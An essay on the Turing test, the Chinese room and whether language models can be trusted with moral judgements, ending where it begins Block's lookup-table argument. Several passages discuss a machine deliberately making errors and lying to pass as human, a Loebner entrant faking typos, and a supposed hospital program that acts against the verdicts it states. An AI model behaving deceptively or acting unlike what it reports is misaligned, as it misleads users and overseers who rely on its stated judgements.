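# The Turing Test, Machine Understanding and Whether AI Can Be Trusted with Value Judgements

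## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

In the Turing test, a human interrogator converses by text and must then say which party is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and language models now pass it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer people and carry out tasks.

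The first question is what we can conclude about a machine's understanding when it passes for human in conversation. The second is whether people can rely on a system that learned from patterns in text to make value judgements, which are verdicts on what is good, right, fair or worth more.

People tend to treat the two questions as one. They take a chatbot to understand because it talks fluently, and because it seems to understand, they let it judge. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), the announcement of a test of moral reasoning, observes that models increasingly feel "more like someone than something" and links that impression to growing trust in the models' judgement. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that recent studies have found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's.

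Both steps can fail. An actor who has learned a surgeon's lines can sound like a surgeon without understanding surgery. A real surgeon who understands transplants may still favour patients who remind him of his own family. Conversely, a points table understands nothing, yet clinic staff who follow it may decide more fairly than they otherwise would at the end of a long shift. Using evidence on one question to answer the other therefore needs its own justification.

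### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Nobody writes rules for it to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and that the network gradually comes to represent the patterns in its data.

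The first stage is pre-training. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. After "The best pet is a", for instance, it assigns probabilities to "dog", "cat" and everything else. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and his dates in office.

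This further training, called post-training, usually combines several methods. Developers show the model good examples of questions with answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. For mathematics and computer code, a program can check whether the answer is correct or the code runs, so developers can reward the model directly for passing.

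Moral questions do not fit that last method well. Lambert contrasts asking who the president is with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The poems cannot be checked against a right answer, so training has to rely on human preference instead. Lambert adds that the answer people choose is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If raters see two poor pieces of moral advice, training still pushes the model towards the one they prefer.

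Some AI developers also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has published such a document for its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it to produce training data and rank responses. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, use "good values" to mean care and practical wisdom rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values", and they generally prefer judgement to strict rules.

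A model's answer to a moral question therefore comes from what people have written about right and wrong, what raters liked, and what the developer wanted. No stage checks a moral answer the way a program checks a sum. This alone doesn't discredit the answers, since children also learn morals from what other people say and approve of. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently researchers thought a machine would need a moral theory written into it by hand, values inferred from human choices, or some equivalent of the way people learn morality. But text prediction followed by post-training turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

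### Pattern matching and understanding

Critics often say that a language model "only matches patterns". In the broad sense, this is true of everything the model does, because all of it comes from regularities in past examples. But the phrase covers three different things, and a valid objection to one may not apply to the others.

Sometimes it means stored answers. A model that has often met a famous dilemma and the commentary on it can repeat that commentary. Sometimes it means surface shortcuts. A model that condemns every story containing the word "lie" will be right fairly often, but wrong about the husband who lies to his wife to keep her birthday party a surprise. It can also mean a general procedure that the network has learned from examples. Researchers trained a small network on clock-style arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised the sums it had seen, and later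 developed a method that also solved sums it had never seen. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount this experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and argue that stored fragments, shortcuts and general procedures exist side by side in the same model. On their view, one has to ask which mechanism a model uses on a given task, because it makes little sense to ask which kind of thing the model is as a whole.

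"Understanding" also has several senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write, and some of that division comes from people using the word in different senses. A taxi driver understands a city in the sense of competent use if she gets passengers where they want to go. She has an internal model if she carries the layout of the streets in her head, so that when a bridge closes she can work out a detour she has never driven. She has a conscious grasp of the city if she is aware of it and the street names mean something to her. A satellite navigation device has the first two, but hardly anyone thinks it has the third.

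Conversation mostly gives evidence of competent use. To find an internal model, researchers have to look inside the network or design tasks that it couldn't solve by memory or shortcuts. There is no agreed test for conscious grasp. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping how things connect, and they look for those connections in a network's internal workings. Their argument leaves open whether the network is conscious.

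### One bed, two patients

Suppose two patients need a hospital's only free intensive-care bed. A woman of 71 has waited nine hours. She has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed and a 20% chance without it. A man of 30 arrived an hour ago. He has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed and a 70% chance without it. She can expect to live another 12 years if she survives, and he can expect to live another 50 if he does.

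All of these are factual claims. The doctors may have them wrong, and better records would then correct them. But they don't say who should get the bed. That depends on what ought to count:

| What should count | The woman gets the bed | The man gets the bed | Who has the better claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival in the bed | 60% | 90% | The man |
| Expected number of survivors | 1.3 | 1.1 | The woman |
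| Expected years of life, both patients together | 42.2 | 47.4 | The man |
| Need (chance of survival without the bed) | 20% | 70% | The woman |
| Time spent waiting | 9 hours | 1 hour | The woman |

The expected number of survivors is the sum of the two patients' chances, which is 0.6 plus 0.7 if she gets the bed and 0.9 plus 0.2 if he does. For years of life, each chance is multiplied by the years that patient could expect. Two doctors can agree on every number in the table and still make different value judgements about who should get the bed, if one thinks age should count (through the years of life ahead) and the other thinks a year of life gives an old woman no weaker a claim than it gives a young man. Factual-sounding language can hide this judgement. "Give the bed to whoever benefits most" favours the woman if benefit means a better chance of survival, and the man if it means more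 years of life.

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into steps that fit this case: picking out the relevant facts (her 20% chance), turning them into considerations (she is in greater need), weighing the considerations against each other, and recommending something that follows from the weighing. Models seem to do well on the early steps. Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and an automated judge found that the lists captured 84 to 89% of the content of checklists by professional philosophers. Four much smaller models managed 81 to 86%. But when the models wrote open-ended analyses of the same cases, the small ones scored only 54 to 58% against the philosophers' lists, and the leading ones 68 to 72%. Zhu and Lazar take the checklists as evidence of substantial moral knowledge, which seems right. But if a small model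 can list considerations nearly as well as a large one, listing them is probably the easy part of deciding who gets the bed.

### What makes a judgement reliable

A judgement that people can rely on has to be stable, valid and acted on.

Stability means giving the same verdict when the same case is repeated or described differently. Researchers can measure it by the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change that should not matter, such as reordering the patients. If a judge gives the bed to the woman in one version and to the man in another, something irrelevant determined at least one of those verdicts, unless the two patients have equally strong claims.

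Stability is not enough, because a judge can be consistently wrong. A test could use pairs of patients who are the same age and have waited equally long for a bed. In each pair, the bed would raise the first patient's chance of survival from 10% to 90%, and the second's from 85% to 90%. None of the five standards in the table favours the second patient, and three clearly favour the first. A judge who always gives the bed to whoever has the better chance without it would choose the second patient every time. These verdicts would all be wrong, even though the flip rate would be zero if each case were retold ten times.

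This judge lacks validity, which means reaching verdicts because of the considerations that ought to decide the case. A correct verdict doesn't prove validity either, since a judge who goes by alphabetical order will get about half of such cases right. Philosophers distinguish moral performance, which is giving correct verdicts, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests for giving the model a ready-made scenario with the moral features already highlighted. In the paper's experiments, as summarised in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally beat non-expert humans on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than humans when the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.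 The problem with the tests remains, though, and the bed example shares it. The example gives the ages, odds and waiting times in a few sentences, while on a real ward someone would have to find them in the charts and notice that they mattered.

The remaining requirement is that the system act on its judgements. A hospital program might recommend the woman whenever a doctor asks, but put the man first when it manages the bed list itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and they hold that in language models the first does not predict the second. This gap may be tolerable in an adviser whose recommendations a human always reviews, but it is not tolerable in a system that acts on its own.

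### Why there is no answer key

Testing validity directly would require a list of cases with the correct verdicts. Such a list is easy to make for arithmetic, but Snoswell and colleagues argue that it is generally out of reach for moral questions, because reasonable people can disagree on most problems of any complexity and no independent standard settles the disagreement. Some answers are still wrong, even where no single answer is right. The paper makes an exception for extreme cases, and no reasonable person would auction the bed to the higher bidder. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports a similar view from Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, that people do disagree about ethics but share a good deal across cultures, such as a dislike of being manipulated.

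Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, often the verdicts of ordinary people recruited online. Those people may not represent the population that the decisions will affect. Even a representative group may have no coherent view to copy. Suppose one member of a panel ranks three patients A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever patient is ranked first, a majority prefers another.

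Experts are the usual alternative. For *MoReBench* (2025), the test that Handoko and colleagues announced, philosophers wrote detailed checklists for analysing moral dilemmas. But experts' standards also have flaws, which can change the results substantially. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written criteria were not general, as the benchmark required them to be. When they rewrote those criteria to meet the requirement, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points for the same answers.

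Consistency can be measured without an answer key, and 28 of the 69 papers measured it. This can reveal a judge who gives different answers to the same question, but not one who gives the same wrong answer every time. Legal rules are a written standard with public authority, and in many countries they would forbid a hospital to choose between the two patients by race or religion. They help much less with the rest of the decision, because the doctors may still have to decide whether the man's fifty years outweigh the woman's nine hours in the waiting room.

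## Turing's imitation game of 1950 and what he claimed for it

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". Turing rejects basing these on common usage because a Gallup poll could then settle the question, which he considers absurd. Within a paragraph, he replaces the question with one about how well a machine could play a game.

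### From a man and a woman to a machine

In the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing his hair as nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can add that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

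Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He proposed to replace "Can machines think?" with this question and others like it.

Readers still disagree about what the machine has to pretend to be. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford took the wording literally. On their reading, the machine pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator, who is looking for differences between women and men, never suspects a machine. In *The Turing Test*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oppy and Dowe defend the usual reading, in which the machine pretends to be a human of either sex. The rest of Turing's text supports the usual reading, since a man takes the woman's part when Turing later restates the game, and his replies to critics concern the difference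 between people and machines.

The typed format separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so lacking skin or a voice does not put a machine at a disadvantage. It also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, a witness (his term for a player who answers questions) declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and finds a checkmate in one move. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness takes about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

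Witnesses may boast of their charm, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. That is reasonable in a test of intellect, but it means the game cannot show whether a witness acts on its value judgements. For example, a machine can claim that it would hand in a lost wallet, but the interrogator cannot check whether it would.

### The forecast and the 50% criterion

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which is some 125 megabytes if he meant binary digits.

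If interrogators are right in 70% of games, they pick the machine as the human in the other 30%, so Turing's forecast required the machine to win at least 30% of its games. The criterion in use today is stricter. As Turney (2001) stated it in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the machine counts as intelligent if the examiner cannot tell the machine from the human more reliably than by random guessing, which means the machine wins about 50% of its games. A machine that won 35% would fulfil Turing's forecast but fail today's criterion. Turing's opening question implies a third standard, because it compares the machine with the man it replaces. If men fooled the interrogator in 40% of games, the machine would have to do so in 40% as well.

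People have often confused these standards. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and some announced that it had passed the Turing test. Even Hayes and Ford, who wanted to take Turing at his word, set the conversation at ten minutes and the machine's success rate at 70%. Oppy and Dowe separate Turing's forecast from his test. The time limit and the percentage belong to the forecast, and anyone who runs the test can set them higher. The forecast was wrong, since no program came close in 2000, but that doesn't count against the test. Turing was more cautious elsewhere, and once said that a machine would take at least 100 years to pass an unrestricted version.

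### Why passing is enough but not required

Turing raised the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Failing the game therefore does not prove that a machine cannot think. Oppy and Dowe give the example of an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

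Turing gives two reasons for taking success in the game seriously, though he never sets them out as one argument. The first is that questions can cover nearly every field of human activity, so a narrow talent isn't enough to do well. The second is that people already attribute thought to one another based on what they say and do.

Turing is less clear about how much success proves. He calls the game a "criterion" for thinking but doesn't say how strict it is. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, takes him to mean that whatever passes must be intelligent, and agrees. Oppy and Dowe take success as evidence that raises the probability of intelligence, by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogators and the number of games. Their reading fits Turing's forecast, which he gave in percentages. It is also easier to defend.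 The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle later imagined machines that converse perfectly and understand nothing. If even one such machine is possible, passing doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it.

### Consciousness, originality and right and wrong

Turing answered nine objections, including one from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, one could know that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. People avoid this conclusion by "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason not to extend the convention to machines.

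This argument works against someone who demands certainty, but Jefferson could have asked for less. When a woman concludes that her brother is in pain, she can rely on more than what he says, because he has a body like hers and cried out before he learned the word "pain". A language model has a very different body, if it has one at all, and it learned from many human descriptions of pain, so its own description of pain is weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from her brother.

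Turing's second reply is an imagined oral examination of a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison, the machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing notes that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and he doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that gave these answers "an easy contrivance".

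Follow-up questions like these are good evidence of competent use. They also make a small stock of prepared answers an unlikely explanation, since the machine has to connect metre, weather, flattery and Dickens in an unpredictable order. But they don't show whether the machine consciously understands what it says, which was Jefferson's subject. Turing partly conceded this. He agreed that there is a mystery about consciousness and denied only that it must be solved before we can answer his question about the game.

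The objection that machines cannot originate anything goes back to Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing answered that machines often surprised him. This is his weakest reply, because by his own account the surprises came from his hurried, careless calculations, and a surprise caused by his own mistakes does not show that the machine originated anything. Turing expected this response, and added that people wrongly assume they see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it. That is true, but the machine is still working out the consequences of what someone put into it.

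Turing's better reply to Lovelace comes at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. The machine would become more likely to repeat behaviour that was rewarded and less likely to repeat behaviour that was punished. He adds that rewards and punishments alone carry too little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's remark fits such a machine poorly, since the teacher does not know how to order most of what it does. Turing's description fits today's language models well, including the use of rewards.

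Turing also listed sixteen things that people say no machine will ever do, including being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and telling right from wrong. He thought people infer these limits from the machines they have seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and short of storage. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines will never do these things, because a few decades of crude machines can't establish what no machine can do. But his reply gives no reason to expect that a machine will succeed at any particular item on the list.

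Turing discussed some of the items separately. In the original printing of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, six of them are followed by page numbers for further discussion. The six include enjoying strawberries and cream but not telling right from wrong, which Turing never returns to.

Turing's reply to another objection suggests why his game would be a poor test of moral judgement. Critics said that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by setting it sums. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A machine that used this strategy on moral questions would give the answer a person would probably give, including the prejudices and the muddle. If most people would favour a patient who resembles them, the machine would do best in the game by favouring that patient too, although a typical judgement may not be a valid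 one.

Two other passages come close to the subject. Turing agreed with his critics that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But he argued that this doesn't prove people aren't machines, because laws of nature could still govern a person who follows no complete set of rules. The same holds for a machine that learned its behaviour. Elsewhere he imagined a machine that accepts "Everything that teacher says is true" and so does its homework when the teacher tells it to. This machine is designed to obey, with no step for checking whether the teacher is right.

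### ELIZA and the Loebner contests

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who later argued against letting computers act as judges, published a program called ELIZA. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist, looking for keywords and returning the user's sentence with the pronouns changed, so that "I am unhappy with my job" might become "Why are you unhappy with your job?" The program contained no information about jobs or unhappiness. Users supplied the meaning themselves, and some of them found its conversation quite human. The tendency to see a mind behind such replies is now called the ELIZA effect. Researchers still use the program as a control in Turing tests.

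According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Weizenbaum described his ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". The resemblance is slight, because ELIZA had no human rival and its users were not trying to expose it as a machine. Oppy and Dowe stress that a machine in Turing's game must repeatedly withstand questions from someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

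The first contest intended to meet that condition took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, with a prize from Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment. Shieber, who was a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program could withstand open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic and banned "trickery or guile". Ten interrogators without expertise in computing talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They then ranked all eight and marked the point in the ranking that they thought separated the machines from the humans.

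Eight of the sixty verdicts on programs (13%) were wrong. Five of the eight concerned the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It used ELIZA's methods and often made no sense, but its nonsense could pass for whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, he suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade. Three interrogators mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, and at least one of them reasoned that no human could know so much.

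Half the interrogators therefore took Weintraub's program for a person, in conversations only slightly longer than Turing's five minutes. That rate exceeded Turing's forecast nine years early, but it should not count as fulfilling it, because it rests on ten conversations and the rules kept interrogators from asking the questions that would have exposed the program. In 1995 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize", but the contests went on into the 2010s and mostly attracted programs of the same kind.

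### Does the game reward tricks and human quirks?

Hayes and Ford argued that the game itself is flawed because a machine that merely thinks well will lose. To win, it must hide any inhuman talent, watch the impression it makes and lie when necessary, so its builders end up with "an artificial con artist". One Loebner Prize winner deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. Turing had already largely conceded the point when he replied that a machine could make deliberate errors in arithmetic.

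They also compared AI with flight. Early inventors put beaks and feathers on their machines because birds were the only flyers they knew, and made quick progress once they stopped copying birds and studied lift and control. This is a good argument against making the test a goal for engineers, but a weaker one against using it as evidence, because a machine that could do everything a bird does in the air would certainly be flying.

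They also complained that the game is an experiment designed to detect nothing. If the interrogator finds no difference, a cleverer one might have. This limits what can be concluded from any single result, but longer games with better interrogators reduce the problem. They were wrong to add that such a test can register only complete success, since a win rate can rise from 10% to 30% to 50%.

French accepted that passing the test would show intelligence, but argued that the test also requires a machine to think like a human. To illustrate this, he imagined an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Its philosophers certify that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters and bats fail because they do not fly like seagulls.

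An interrogator could exploit this with what French called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. Examples are how good a name "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, and how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. The interrogator would first put such questions to a sample of people, then pick as the human the witness whose ratings were closer to theirs. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do.

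Turney tested this the following year by using a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages to count how often certain words appeared near each other. For "Flugly" he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu" close to "bear", "accountant" or "actress", and converted the frequencies to a scale from 1 to 10 by a rule he had fixed in advance. The teddy bear scored 10, an accountant in a comedy film 2 and the film star 1, which is the order French had predicted for people. Turney chose the search terms himself and tried only a handful of questions, so he was far from building a machine that could pass the Turing test. But people's associations show up in what they write, and a program with no experience of teddy bears can pick up many of them from text alone.

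That undermines French's reason for thinking that a machine without a human life must fail. But his rigorous test, which uses ratings collected in advance, is still much harder than five minutes of ordinary chat, so passing the short version does not fully refute him. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, later recommended that computers interact with people instead of imitating them.

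### Did Turing mean anyone to run the test?

Hayes and Ford read the game as a definite goal for research, but others think this misreads the kind of paper Turing wrote. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper "as propaganda", according to Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Whitby, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, points out that Turing was careful to call it a "game" and that commentators made it a test.

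Gonçalves develops this view furthest. He reads the game as a thought experiment whose conditions were concessions to particular opponents. Turing had accepted chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. His critics dismissed chess as a matter of rules and treated language as the mark of thought, so he based the game on conversation. On this account, the Loebner contests follow Weizenbaum, who asked how easily a program could fool people, rather than Turing, who asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation.

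Turing's paper supports reading the game as either a thought experiment or a practical test. He considered trying the experiment at once with several interrogators and keeping statistics, but answered that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones available, which suggests a thought experiment. Yet he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this to mean building a machine that learns, but Turing's forecast included a time limit and a percentage, which gave people a reason to run the game and count the results. Turing probably didn't need a contest for his argument in 1950 but expected that someone would eventually hold one.

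Gonçalves also claims that Turing excluded any machine built specially to pass the test. His best evidence is a 1951 radio talk in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a result fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". The 1950 paper supports the claim less clearly. Turing says in one passage that human-like errors arise naturally from learning, without special coaching, but in another he has the machine make them deliberately to confuse the interrogator. He noticed the conflict and left readers to reconcile the two passages.

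The distinction matters for judging a machine that passes. Weintraub's program succeeded because its topic allowed nonsense, and people learned about interrogators from its success. Gonçalves argues that people have learned from the success of language models that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who, before this happened, would have said that learning and using a language takes no intelligence. Jefferson, however, would have wanted to know whether the machine felt anything when it wrote the sonnet.

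## The Chinese room and the lookup table: imagined machines that converse without understanding

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols he can't read. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous store of conversations. Either could pass for human in Turing's game, but their inventors held that neither would understand the conversation. Searle meant his argument to apply to every computer program, and Block only to programs that work in a particular way.

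### Searle's room

Searle was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained a script, a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers said it literally understood the stories.

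Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows so little Chinese that he might not be able to tell it from Japanese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for which shapes to hand back in response to others. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story about a hamburger and some questions, and the shapes he hands back are the answers. Eventually nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what the story is about.

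The argument has five steps:

1. According to the view that Searle calls strong AI, running the right program is enough for understanding.
2. The man in the room runs the program, because he carries out the same steps on the same symbols as a computer would.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.
5. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese merely by running the program either.

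Searle argues that a program handles symbols only by their shape (syntax), whereas thoughts are about things (semantics). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his 2010 restatement that "we cannot get from syntactical to the semantic" with syntactical operations alone.

Searle believed that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines. He also allowed that an artificial device, or a Martian made of different stuff, might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers, and compared this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

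A simulated storm isn't wet, but a computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill does produce the total. Whether simulated understanding is real understanding therefore depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and that depends on what "understanding" means. Searle grants that the man in the room uses Chinese competently, but denies that he has thoughts about hamburgers when he handles the symbol for them. In later work, Searle tied having such thoughts closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support that connection, since someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

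### Does the whole room understand?

Researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

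A defender can reply that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd. The English system knows that the story is about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

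Searle is right that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, but his own answer has a similar gap. He infers that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't. This kind of inference can fail, since a man's pancreas regulates his blood sugar even if he has no idea how to do it. Inferences from a part to the whole can fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher David Cole, who imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and that none of them understood English. Cole would still understand English. These examples don't prove that the room understands Chinese, but they show that the man's ignorance can't settle the matter. Searle then has to fall back on the claim that symbols handled by shape alone never acquire meaning, which is the claim the room was supposed to support.

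The two sides also mean different things by "understand". In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game, or even that it was a game. Anyone who loses to that person has still lost at chess, so something is playing chess competently, and the best candidate is the person together with the instructions. A defender of the systems reply can likewise say that the person and the rules together understand Chinese, in the sense that they use it competently. The defender can add that rules good enough for any conversation would have to contain an internal model of restaurants, customers and burned food. Searle means a conscious grasp of what the words mean, and the quality of the answers doesn't show whether the system has it.

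### Robots and water pipes

Supporters of the robot reply, which came from Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. On this view, a system understands "hamburger" partly because it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle observed that this concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about what the symbols mean.

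This shows that the camera doesn't teach the man Chinese, but not that the robot's symbols lack meaning, because the man is again only a part of the robot. Similarly, the nerve fibres that run from a woman's eye to her brain don't understand the signals they carry, even though she understands what she sees.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story and answers questions. Defenders of the reply asked why we should say that she understands Chinese if this machine doesn't. They think understanding depends on a system's internal organisation. Searle replaced the computer with a network of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which taps to turn, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the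 pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, objects that nobody can picture Searle's network of water pipes well enough to judge it. The smallest pipe most people have seen is about two million times as wide as a synapse, so the network would be roughly the size of Great Britain. Novelli says the water would have to move at over 600 times the speed of light to keep up with a brain. His figures don't support this, because nerve impulses travel at up to 100 metres a second, and two million times that is about two-thirds of the speed of light. Searle could also let the water run slowly. At one metre a second, a reply that takes a person one second would take the network about six years.

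So the laws of physics don't rule out a slow version, but Novelli's main point stands. Few people have reliable intuitions about plumbing that is the size of a country and takes six years to output the word "hello". Searle offers little besides intuition. He compares understanding to photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemistry, but he doesn't identify which property of neurons produces understanding or how to test for it.

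### What philosophers answered

Searle's conclusion is nonetheless the majority view among philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from October and November 2020 in which about 1,030 philosophers answered a question on the Chinese room. Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15% gave another answer.

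The question did not specify a sense of understanding, or whether it concerned the man or the whole system. Someone who thinks the room has an internal model of restaurants but no consciousness could reasonably have chosen either answer. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who saw this question had volunteered to answer extra ones. They answered two years before ChatGPT's release.

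Respondents who denied that the room understands could still accept that machines might be conscious. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it. For the AI systems of 2020, the figures were 3% and 82%.

### Block's store of conversations

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

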